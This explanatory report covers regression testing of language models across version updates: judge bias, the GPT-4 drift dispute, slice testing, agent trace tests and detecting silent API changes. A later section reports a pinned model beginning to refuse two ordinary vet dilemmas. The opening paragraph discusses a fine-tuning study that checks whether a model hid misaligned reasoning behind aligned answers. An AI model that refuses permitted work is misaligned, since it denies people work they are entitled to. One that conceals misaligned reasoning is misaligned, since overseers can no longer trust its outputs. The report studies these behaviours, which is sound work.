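The model does not seem to have planned misaligned behaviour and then hidden it. For the 75% version, the judge found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases, although Kaplan had validated the judge on answers, not reasoning. One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning may give the model's original safety training more influence. Fine-tuning on harmful answers that include reasoning would help to separate these explanations, because the first predicts that the drop would then also appear with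 reasoning on.

### Whether a judge's biases cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge can be weaker than the model it grades, because any bias that stays the same before and after an update cancels in the comparison. This is true of a judge that adds half a point to every rating. With pass-or-fail grading, constant errors also shrink real differences, as Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows. Let Se be the share of good answers that the judge passes and Sp the share of bad answers that it fails. If both stay the same:

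measured change = (Se + Sp − 1) × true change

With Se at 90% and Sp at 95%, a true change of 10 points would look like 8.5.

The argument fails when the judge's accuracy differs between versions. In Schultzberg's example, a new version raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%, but the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, compared with 90% of the old version's. The measured change is −0.25 percentage points, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline. Adding more questions reduces the random error in this estimate but doesn't correct the bias.

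The null test, which Kaplan cites as evidence that biases cancel, cannot detect a difference in the judge's accuracy between versions. It compares two samples from one version, so the judge is equally accurate on both by design. An update could make the judge less accurate by changing the style of the answers, and every null test would still pass.

In practice, a judge's accuracy varies with the model it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B graded two models' answers to biology questions. Its Se + Sp − 1 was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B. Two versions of one model may differ less than these two models do.

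A scorer's accuracy can also vary between prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then applied different kinds of pressure in follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer looked accurate overall, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts. With this scorer, the measured rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher after a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. With a separate language model as the reference scorer, the difference was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

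Kaplan's main result is unlikely to be an error of this kind. In Schultzberg's model, the false difference cannot exceed the larger of the changes in Se and Sp, so the judge's accuracy would have to shift by about 30 points to create a false 30-point drop. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also found a large drop with reasoning off and almost none with it on. But a 3-point shift in the judge's accuracy could create or hide a 3-point drop, which is about the smallest that Kaplan's test can detect.

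A tester can check for this by having people label a random sample of answers from each version under each condition. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that uses such labels to correct the measured pass rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The tester has to estimate Se and Sp separately for each version and condition, which can take many labels. With 48 labelled answers per prompt, Crayton's corrected estimate of one difference had an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. When the reference model instead labelled both answers in each of 300 matched pairs, the interval for the same difference narrowed to between 2.1 and 11.8 points.

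## Regression testing when the model version changes

In mid-2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The study compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Scientific American reported that, in the study's first version, GPT-4 recognized 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June.

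### The dispute over GPT-4

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that people were mistaking changed behaviour for lost ability. All 500 numbers in the test by Chen and colleagues were prime, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own test with composites suggested that only the model's usual guess had changed. When Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their test, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%.

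The two teams used different composites, which explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March version of GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, which removes about 95% of the composites in the range. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" for the rest. It could probably spot easy composites, but there is little evidence that it could test hard ones. The June version called almost every number composite, so its answers gave almost no information about which numbers were prime.

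Chen and colleagues had better evidence of a regression in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. When the prompt told it to think step by step, the March version did so in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version skipped the steps and averaged 4 characters. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this result but thought it mattered little, because even the March version often listed possible divisors without dividing by them.

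A second task, which Chen and colleagues added after that reply, is harder to explain as a change of guess. The model had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on 500 of these questions:

| | No instruction to reason | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
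| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better. With it, the June version scored 48 points lower, because it again gave only a final answer. The difference in differences is about −53 points. This was a large regression for anyone whose prompt relied on that instruction, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to work through the steps.

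The code test also showed a gain and a loss, with GPT-4 becoming better at solving programming problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems and asked for "the code only". The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. In a later version of the study, they removed the extra text before testing the code, and the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

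Formatting can also make an update look like a large improvement. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. Its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had often failed to follow the format that the agent's software expected.

The original prime and code tests therefore gave no evidence of lost ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued. The update could still break a working application, as Chen and colleagues argued and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted.

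### Why testers score slices

Ma and colleagues provided early figures on how often a model update makes an existing prompt less accurate. They treated every pair of their five OpenAI models as a possible update and tested the 10 resulting updates with four prompts on two sets of online comments. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons (58.8%), and in 33 of those it fell by more than 5 points. The comparisons overlap because one weak model appears in several pairs. Across just the four updates between consecutive models, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 comparisons.

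More than half of the updates, including the gpt-3.5-turbo one, improved results for some prompts and worsened them for others on the same task. A prompt with a detailed definition of toxicity did best on general internet comments for four models in a row. On the fifth, it fell 8.7 points behind the prompt with examples.

A test that fails whenever an update gets one previously correct answer wrong would reject almost every update, but overall accuracy can hide a serious regression. Only 41 of the 1,000 internet comments that Ma and colleagues used were toxic. If an update made a model miss 12 more of them, its accuracy on toxic comments would fall by 29 percentage points, but its overall accuracy would fall by only 1.2. A model that answered "non-toxic" every time would score 95.9% on this set, higher than any combination of model and prompt they tried.

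This imbalance may also explain why text-davinci-003 did better than its predecessor on internet comments and worse on GitHub discussions. If the update made the model less likely to call a text toxic, its accuracy would rise on a set that is 4% toxic and fall on one that is 43% toxic. Ma and colleagues suspect a new training method, which could have caused such a shift. Like the prime-number result, this would be a change in the model's usual answer, and scoring toxic and harmless texts separately would reveal it.

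Slices can also show where regressions are concentrated. Most of the right-to-wrong flips occurred in the toxic GitHub discussions. Discussions in which people attacked someone's code made up 21.6% of that toxic set and 33.3% of its flips. That slice contains only about 16 discussions, so the pattern justifies collecting more examples but isn't a firm finding. Ma and colleagues could find it only because an earlier study had labelled the discussions, and many datasets have no such labels.

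### How far scores moved in open models

Fan and colleagues asked whether an organisation can keep quoting an old safety or fairness score after a new model generation comes out. They tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks, which gave 40 changes from one generation to the next. The average absolute change was 8.0 points, compared with an estimated 2.2 points from noise alone. They estimated the noise by simulating answers from models whose accuracy stayed the same across generations.

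The simulation treats the results from three prompt templates as independent, although all three used the same questions. Even if the extra templates added no information, noise would produce an average change of just under 4 points, about half the measured change.

Scores fell in 19 of the 40 cases (47.5%). Six of those falls were smaller than 2.2 points, so the study doesn't establish that nearly half of the changes were real regressions. It does give good evidence that, in these model families, an old score poorly predicts a new generation's score.

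The largest losses came between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, when scores fell on all five benchmarks. On questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the score fell from 51.3% to 24.7%. Some of these losses could come from answers being cut off. Answers were limited to 64 tokens, and one of the three templates asked the model to explain its choice before software took the last option letter in the text as the answer. If the newer model wrote longer explanations, it could have reached the limit before giving its final answer. The stored counts of correct answers don't show whether this happened.

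The study also covers only models with up to 12 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. Four of the five benchmarks were altered versions, and two of those four used labels generated by simple rules. Three of the eight generation changes also changed the model's size, but the average shift in the other five was similar, at 7.7 points. A company can't use these results to predict how far the scores of a large commercial model will move.

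### A procedure for testing an upgrade

Many teams start testing too late. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, reports that four in five genuine migrations from retired models happened after the old model was no longer available. By then a team can't collect new baseline answers from it.

The team should first save the old model's answers as a baseline while its endpoint still works, along with the exact prompt, model snapshot, reasoning level, sampling settings, harness version and grading method. Otherwise it may be unable to tell which of these caused a difference. It should also keep earlier prompts, because one that did worse than another on the old model may do better on the new one.

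The team can then test the new version with the existing prompt, which shows what users would get if only the model changed. If the scores fall, the team can adjust the prompt and test again. The adjusted prompt needs a final test on new questions, because repeated editing can fit a prompt to the questions used to improve it.

Next, the team chooses its slices. Good candidates are common tasks, rare tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, and kinds of input the model has failed on before. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of core tasks and past failures whenever the model, the prompt template or the underlying document collection changes.

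Each slice needs enough items to reveal a loss that matters. If 15% of results flip in either direction, a slice with 41 items can reliably detect only drops of about 15 points or more. Detecting a 5-point drop would take about 370 items. Rare slices therefore need more examples than a random sample of requests would provide, and their scores should be reported separately.

Repeated runs of the old version show how much each slice's score varies without an update. Suppose five runs give scores of 80.5, 81, 82, 83 and 83.5. Their standard deviation, s, is about 1.3 points. For a single run of each version, a simple threshold that noise would exceed about 5% of the time is:

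threshold = 1.645 × √2 × s ≈ 3 points

The √2 appears because both scores vary. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the threshold should be somewhat wider. The threshold also accounts only for random variation on these questions. Drawing conclusions about other questions requires a significance test.

The team should set a second threshold for the largest loss it is willing to accept before seeing the new version's results. A 2-point loss in one slice may be clearly real but harmless, while an uncertain 5-point loss in another may justify more testing.

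Chen and colleagues gave an opinion survey to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, and 27% of the answers differed between the two. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Random variation therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference between the versions.

The tests should include the constraints in the production prompt both separately and together, because testing them only separately can miss a regression. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to edit sentences by adding a comma to each word, removing quotation marks or capitalizing letters. With one instruction at a time, its success rate changed by 4 points or less between March and June. When it had to add commas and remove quotation marks together, the rate fell by 24 points over the same period.

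After scoring the slices, someone should read the answers that flipped. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, mostly because the June version capitalized the first letter of the answer. That could break software that accepts only lower case, but a developer who read a few answers could fix it with one line of code. If wrong answers had caused the same drop, it would need a different fix.

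Retesting only the questions on which the old model seemed unsure saves effort but is risky. Ma and colleagues estimated confidence by running the same input 20 times, and 63.8% of the right-to-wrong flips involved answers that were the same in all 20 runs. Sheng and Lu compared several signals for predicting which answers an update would break. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences between the two models' probabilities worked better for harder mathematics and code. Combining signals rarely helped.

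Software can make reading flips faster. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents an Adobe tool for moving a prompt from one model to another. The tool shows two models' answers side by side and can hide pairs whose scores differ by less than a chosen tolerance. GPT-4 then describes how the two sets of answers differ, and GPT-3.5 marks the answers that contain a particular error.

In 15-minute sessions, twelve engineers and researchers looked through answers with planted errors, and found 165 errors with RETAIN and 86 with a spreadsheet. The average number of error types they found was only slightly higher with RETAIN (2.56 compared with 2.22), so most of the gain came from finding more errors of the same types. In a separate test on 100 artificial examples, RETAIN marked only 38% of the answers that contained a given error. It can suggest a slice worth testing, but its count would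 probably understate how common the problem is.

The last step is deciding whether to release the new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) proposes that a company write down how its model may behave, group its tests by risk, and block an update that falls below a set standard in any group. In exploratory trials on several model versions, the targeted tests revealed losses that did not show up in the overall scores. A team can release the new version if every important slice stays within its acceptable loss, and hold it back if one clearly doesn't. If the result for a slice is uncertain, the team can run more tests or keep that slice on the old version for as long as the provider offers it.

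Going back to the old version can also cause regressions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced a regression of 6.7%. Moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. Rollbacks therefore need testing too, especially if users rely on things that only the new version gets right.

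### Testing agents, whose runs can branch

Each decision an agent makes can change what it sees next, so two versions may complete the same task by different routes. Comparing their actions line by line would flag many harmless differences, but checking only the final result can miss a skipped safety check or an unnecessary purchase. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue that tests should examine the whole recorded run, or trace, including tool calls and the responses to them. A mistake at step 7 might become visible only at step 50. They add that there is still no accepted measure of how much of an agent's possible behaviour a set of tests covers.

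Testing agents is also expensive. In Bhardwaj's example, a regression check runs 50 tasks 100 times each, which costs $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex run costs $5 to $15. Bhardwaj's framework, AgentAssay, uses sequential tests to reduce the number of runs. It returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, and sends inconclusive results to a person.

For routine checks, Bhardwaj suggests at most 30 runs per task and says this is enough to detect drops of 15 points or more. That seems optimistic when both versions' success rates have to be estimated. With 30 runs of each version, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a fall from 95% to 80% only a little more than half the time. Inconclusive verdicts will probably be common with so few runs, and a team shouldn't treat them as passes.

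AgentAssay also tries to learn more from each run by comparing traces. It turns a trace into 14 numbers that describe features such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, whether it recovered from errors and how much the run cost. Hotelling's T² test then compares the average of these numbers for the two versions:

T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (f̄₂ − f̄₁)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄₂ − f̄₁)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, f̄₁ and f̄₂ are the two average lists of numbers, and S measures how the numbers normally vary together. A large T² means the versions differ by more than their ordinary variation would explain, but it doesn't show which version is better. An agent that completes a task in fewer steps could trigger the test as easily as one that skips a necessary check.

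Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, at a total cost of $227. The main result is that comparing traces had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, while comparing passes and failures had none. But every agent passed every run in that experiment, and Bhardwaj had not introduced any known regression, so the 86% detection rate could reflect real differences between runs or a high rate of false alarms. A null test and a test of a deliberately damaged agent would distinguish these explanations. Bhardwaj says experiments with induced regressions are still in preparation.

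The runs were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hours. Bhardwaj reports that the full system can reach a verdict at no extra cost by analysing stored traces. This saving is limited for a version upgrade, because a new version has no stored traces until somebody runs it. Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing a new version still requires some live runs.

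Replaying a recorded run is another way to deal with branching. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the inputs and outputs of each model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then replay the recorded outputs up to a chosen point and run selected later parts live with new code. This recreates the situation that led to a failure without relying on the agent to repeat its mistake.

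In one Chronicle example, a user asks to sell about $1,000 of stock, and the model passes 1,000 to the trading tool, which reads it as a number of shares. The resulting order is worth about $190,000. Chronicle replays the model's recorded request but runs the trading tool live. The test fails with the original tool and passes once the developer adds a limit that blocks the order. If the test also replayed the tool's recorded output, it would show the same bad trade whether or not the limit existed.

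Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six failures, each with only three steps, and its tests gave the correct result on all six. They then made 192 small changes to the code of the corrected tools. Chronicle's tests caught 51 of these changes, while tests that replayed every output caught none. Most of the missed changes had no effect on the recorded input, and none of them let the original unsafe action through. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, fixes and checks themselves and simulated the model's answers. The results therefore show that the mechanism works in simple cases, but not how often it would catch faults in a real agent.

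Replaying the old model's answers can test the safeguards around the model, but not the new model itself. To test an upgrade, the developer has to run the new model live from the chosen point, several times, because its answers will vary. If the new model calls a replayed tool more often than the old one did, Chronicle stops with an error because it has no recorded response to return. The developer would then need to run that tool live too, in a test environment where a mistaken trade or deleted file does no harm.

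## Detecting unannounced changes behind an API

Developers know when to run a regression test if they upgrade to a new model version themselves, but not if the provider changes something behind an endpoint without announcing it. Public documentation only partly solves this problem. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine model providers. All nine offered versioned model names, but fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the provider's published safety evaluation. DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name deepseek-chat over 19 months.

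Running a benchmark continuously would reveal many unannounced changes, but it is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They wanted a test cheap enough to run every hour on hundreds of endpoints. If a model's weights are public, a tester can compare an endpoint with a trusted copy, but for a closed model the only baseline is the endpoint's own earlier outputs.

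### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities p_i at a temperature of 1. The answer alone shows which token the software drew, while the log probabilities also show how close the alternatives were. One response therefore carries much more information about the model. Chauvin and colleagues use it as follows:

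1. Send a fixed prompt, the single letter "x", and request one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. Collect N responses from each of two periods. The numbers vary a little even if nothing has changed, because of the rounding differences that come with server load and hardware.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
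4. Calculate the average absolute difference between the two periods, over all n tokens that appeared:

S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i(1) − ā_i(2)|

5. Pool the 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N, and recalculate S. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share of them with an S at least as large as the real one.

One arbitrary prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually changes weights throughout it, which shifts the output probabilities on almost any input. Prompts of up to 33 tokens did only about 1% better than a prompt containing just the letter "x".

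To measure accuracy, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models, set some of the weights to zero or added random noise, and the changes ranged from tiny to severe. They compared their method with two others. One used 100 algebra questions from the MMLU exam. The other, Model Equality Testing, compared the text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts.

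The table gives each method's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a comparison in which the model changed produces a higher statistic than one in which it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
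| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of prompts per hour. Each test in the accuracy experiment compared ten rounds with ten others, so collecting the new data at that rate would take ten hours. Collecting ten rounds every hour would cost about $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking and over $3,000 a year for the algebra questions.

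Log-probability tracking's advantage in cost is much clearer than its advantage in average accuracy, because the accuracy intervals for the first two methods overlap. The difference was larger for small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected a change when about one weight in a thousand had been set to zero, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and changes the model far less.

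The main limitation is that the method needs log probabilities, which many endpoints don't return. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. A provider can also make the method more expensive by raising the minimum output length. In September 2025, requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own API still accepted one.

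### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. At that frequency, even a false alarm rate of 1% per test would produce about 88 false alarms a year on each endpoint, so an AUC of 0.915 is not enough by itself for a usable alarm. They therefore compared each 24-response window with the one before it and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

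An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The field study would therefore have missed many of the small changes the method detected in the laboratory.

It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate changes may be slightly lower. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37. This partly reflects which endpoints the researchers tracked, but rates also differed between providers. OpenAI, Azure and xAI had 3 suspected changes in a combined 11.3 years of tracking, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate.

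The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real or what caused them. The strict threshold makes random noise an unlikely explanation for most, but either new weights or new processors could produce a change that passes it.

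### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Most endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable.

The formula for p_i shows why such prompts are sensitive. With two leading tokens, the probability of the first depends on the gap between their numbers, z₁ − z₂, divided by the temperature:

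p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂) / T))

If the two tokens are tied, each has a probability of 50% at any temperature. Suppose an update raises the first token's logit, z₁, by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, its probability, p₁, rises only to 51%, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%, and a few samples are enough. On an ordinary prompt with a clear winner, lowering the temperature makes a small update harder to detect, because the model gives the same token before and after it.

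Exact ties should almost never occur in theory. In practice, rounding and variation between servers make near-ties behave like ties, and the researchers found them by trial and error. They sent random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They then sampled each border input 50 times as a reference. Each later check used five border inputs with three samples each, and compared the new shares of each token, q_i, with the reference shares, p_i:

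total variation distance = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

If an even split between two tokens collapses to one of them, the distance is 0.5. Using several prompts reduces false alarms, because on a single prompt an unchanged model with an even split will give the same token three times in a row in a quarter of checks. The chance of this on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

On an extended version of the same set of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's price covers a full set of new samples every hour, so the fair comparison with log-probability tracking is $1.40, not $0.14. Testing with only the text therefore adds only $0.80 a year.

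The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. They counted a change as lasting only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days, so they could not detect changes near the start or end of the trial.

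One of the eight detections has been publicly confirmed. According to the changelog of the hosting company Together AI, on 29 January it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. This shows how large a change can occur under an old name. The other seven detections have no public confirmation, although two may be related to another redirection in the same changelog.

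B3IT is poorly suited to some current models. It requires access to the first token the model generates, which was unavailable on two endpoints because the provider hid the reasoning that came first. It also requires a temperature at or near zero, which some recent models do not accept. Border inputs for one model are no more likely than chance to work on another, so the tester may have to search for new ones after detecting a change.

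### Behavioural fingerprints

Leshin and colleagues avoid that search by sending the same prompts to every endpoint. Their system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 requests for a few tokens each and converts every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The collection of embeddings is the endpoint's fingerprint. For each prompt, the system calculates the energy distance between old responses X and new responses Y:

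energy distance = 2 × avg|X − Y| − avg|X − X′| − avg|Y − Y′|

The first term measures the distance between new and old responses. The other two subtract the distances between responses from the same period, so a model whose answers naturally vary does not appear to have changed. The system adds up the distances over all prompts, gets a p-value by shuffling, and combines the p-values over time into an e-value. When the e-value crosses a threshold, the system records a change and takes the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

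In controlled trials, the researchers secretly replaced a model with one from another family, upgraded its version, changed the serving software or compressed the weights. The next hourly fingerprint revealed each change. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. These results are useful for judging sensitivity, but the published trials don't include a long run on an unchanged endpoint to establish the false alarm rate.

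During monitoring of Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot, in November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint registered as a change, while none from Moonshot's own endpoint did. An endpoint that appears to change every few hours probably sends requests to several different setups. A single baseline fingerprint describes such an endpoint poorly, and a monitor cannot easily distinguish this constant variation from a series of updates.

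An earlier method gives a better idea of what has changed. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. If emotional tone has shifted, for example, the developer knows where to look first. But the method needs a lot of text (2,000 reviews from each OpenAI model in their study). Their comparisons were also mostly between clearly different models, so they provide less evidence about small updates.

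### Why a change is not necessarily a loss

All these methods measure the size of a change but not its direction. Swapping the old and new responses leaves S, the total variation distance and the energy distance unchanged, so an improvement triggers the same alarm as an equally large decline. This was true even of the algebra questions in Chauvin and colleagues' comparison, because the statistic was the absolute change in accuracy on each question.

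Some alarms come from changes that users might never notice. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it isn't evidence that the answers got worse. In the 189-endpoint study, one endpoint began returning tokens with different text but the same probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

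The size of a detected change is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. A new system prompt that makes the model greet users differently could completely change the first token and leave the rest of the answer as good as before. A method sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning will also report many changes too small to matter. This sensitivity helps a researcher who needs identical conditions, but a company that cares about answer quality needs a second test to measure it.

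### From a cheap alarm to a quality test

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method to trigger deeper investigations. If a proper quality test costs $50, running it every hour would cost $438,000 a year. Running it only after alarms would cost about $650 a year, assuming the endpoint changes about once a year and there is one false alarm a month.

After an alarm, the developer should first repeat the cheap check to see whether the change lasts, and confirm that their own prompt and harness have not changed. They should then run the quality test and have one judge grade the new answers alongside answers stored before the alarm.

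Several kinds of regression would not trigger the alarm:

- Changes that appear late in an answer. A provider could make answers shorter by raising the probability of the token that ends them. The first token would stay the same.
- Changes that affect only some requests. A router might send long conversations to a different server, or a new safety classifier might react only to medical questions. The prompt "x" would reveal neither.
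- Gradual changes. Comparing each day with the day before can miss a drift that adds up over months. Keeping a fixed baseline, as Stability Monitor does until it detects a change, makes this less likely.
- Changes outside the API. A probe sent directly to an endpoint says nothing about a new system prompt in the provider's chatbot.

A provider could also recognize the monitoring prompts and answer them with the old model, but Chauvin and colleagues think being caught doing this would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

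A scheduled quality test, perhaps monthly, can catch some of what the alarm misses. But if all its tasks are short, it will also miss faults that affect only long conversations. The best protection is to include the unusual requests that matter most to users in both the hourly probes and the quality test. For a medical product, that would mean adding a few medical prompts to the probes, even though a single-letter prompt is enough to detect most changes in the weights.

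### Changed behaviour under a pinned name

Two studies from 2026 found different behaviour under model names that each refer to one fixed snapshot, which should rule out the most obvious cause of change, a switch to a newer version. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, noticed it in Claude Sonnet 4.6 while testing how the form of a question affects models' answers to moral dilemmas. The model's name, claude-sonnet-4-6, contains no date, but Anthropic states that it identifies a single snapshot, not whichever version is newest.

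Huang compared 768 matched trials from June and August. The last two rows of the table measure biases on a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means no bias:

| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Length of thinking at low effort (characters) | 279 | 0 |
| Effect of the order of the options, thinking off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Effect of asking "approve" or "oppose", thinking off | −0.273 | −0.273 |

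The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about a vet. Whether it got worse depends on the measure. The weaker effect of option order is an improvement, the new refusals are arguably a loss, and the model could be less accurate on harder tasks now that it no longer thinks. Averaging the two biases would have shown a modest improvement and hidden that only one of them had changed.

Huang's design rules out several other explanations. The questions and the requested effort were the same, and thinking was off in the last two rows, so a change in the amount of reasoning cannot explain the smaller order effect. Both rounds used the same command-line program, which matters because such programs add their own text. By default, the Claude program added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools. Huang used a minimal configuration, whose added text stayed the same apart from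 the date and the program's version number.

Other explanations remain possible. The model could read the date and version number, which differed between the rounds, although it is hard to see why they would halve one bias and leave the other untouched. The program could also have changed how it translated "low effort" into a setting, which comparing the added text would not reveal. Such a change could explain the missing thinking, but not the change with thinking off. The refusals are especially sensitive to settings. In one collection period, Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of the 480 rating questions about the vet with thinking off and none with a fixed thinking budget.

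Random variation is a more serious concern for the order effect, because the estimate comes from only 11 matched groups and is the more striking of two biases that Huang examined. Two larger comparisons showed similar falls of 41% to 48%, which makes chance less likely. Huang also repeated identical prompts on two other Claude models two to four weeks apart, and 97.5% and 98.8% of the answers matched. Sonnet 4.6 has no equivalent figure, and it can't be assumed to be as consistent, since GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time over a shorter period.

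There is therefore good evidence that Sonnet 4.6's behaviour changed, but it does not show why. Anthropic says that when a model starts behaving unexpectedly under a stable name, the most likely explanation is an update to its serving software. Huang found no notice of the change, and argues that losing all thinking at low effort goes beyond the "minor differences" that Anthropic expects from such updates. Outsiders cannot independently check Anthropic's claim that the weights stayed the same.

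In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to decide how much to invest in a start-up whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini ran 5,400 calls in September 2025 and repeated them a year later with byte-identical prompts. The model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size, and the overall pattern of biases was significantly different.

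Facchini called the API directly, so no intermediate program could have altered the requests. But the 2025 run did not record which model name the API returned, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so Facchini relies on the saved program code to identify the first model. Both runs left most settings at OpenAI's defaults, which could have changed between the runs. Facchini therefore describes a change in how OpenAI served the model as an interpretation, not an established cause.

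Anyone comparing results from different dates can guard against unannounced changes with fairly little effort. Huang recommends rerunning part of the old test before combining old and new data, and reporting how far the repeated results differ from the originals. Recording the model name returned with each response, as Facchini did from 2026 onwards, makes it easier to work out later what changed.

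## Regressions that reached users and why testing missed them

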